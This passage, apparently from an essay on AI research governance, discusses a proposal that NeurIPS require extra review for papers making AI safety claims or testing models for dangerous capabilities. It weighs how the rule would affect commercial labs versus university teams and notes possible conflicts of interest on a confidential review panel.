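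The proposal influences commercial labs less than academic groups. Labs make most of their claims about specific products in system cards, which don't need a conference's approval. Peer review also takes months, and OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Astra in less than three months. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that labs submit their most important technical work to NeurIPS because peer review gives it a legitimacy that a company website can't. That may be true of a new training method, but a lab can reassure customers about a model without a conference paper.

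The rule would require extra paperwork for any paper that tests a model for dangerous skills in areas such as biological weapons or hacking, whatever the results. A university team would have to complete it to get the publication it needs, while a lab could post the same result on its own website instead. Whitley's theory predicts this difference, because a field's judgement controls only people whose careers depend on it.

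The confidential panel could also have conflicts of interest. Its members would be academics and government staff with no recent ties to the labs, but METR, one of the suggested hosts for the reviews, needs the labs' permission for much of its other work. The first-year questions avoid this problem and would take most authors a few minutes to answer. They would also provide a rare measurement of how much labs value academic recognition, because labs that kept submitting safety claims and supplied the evidence would be accepting a real burden to win other researchers' approval.
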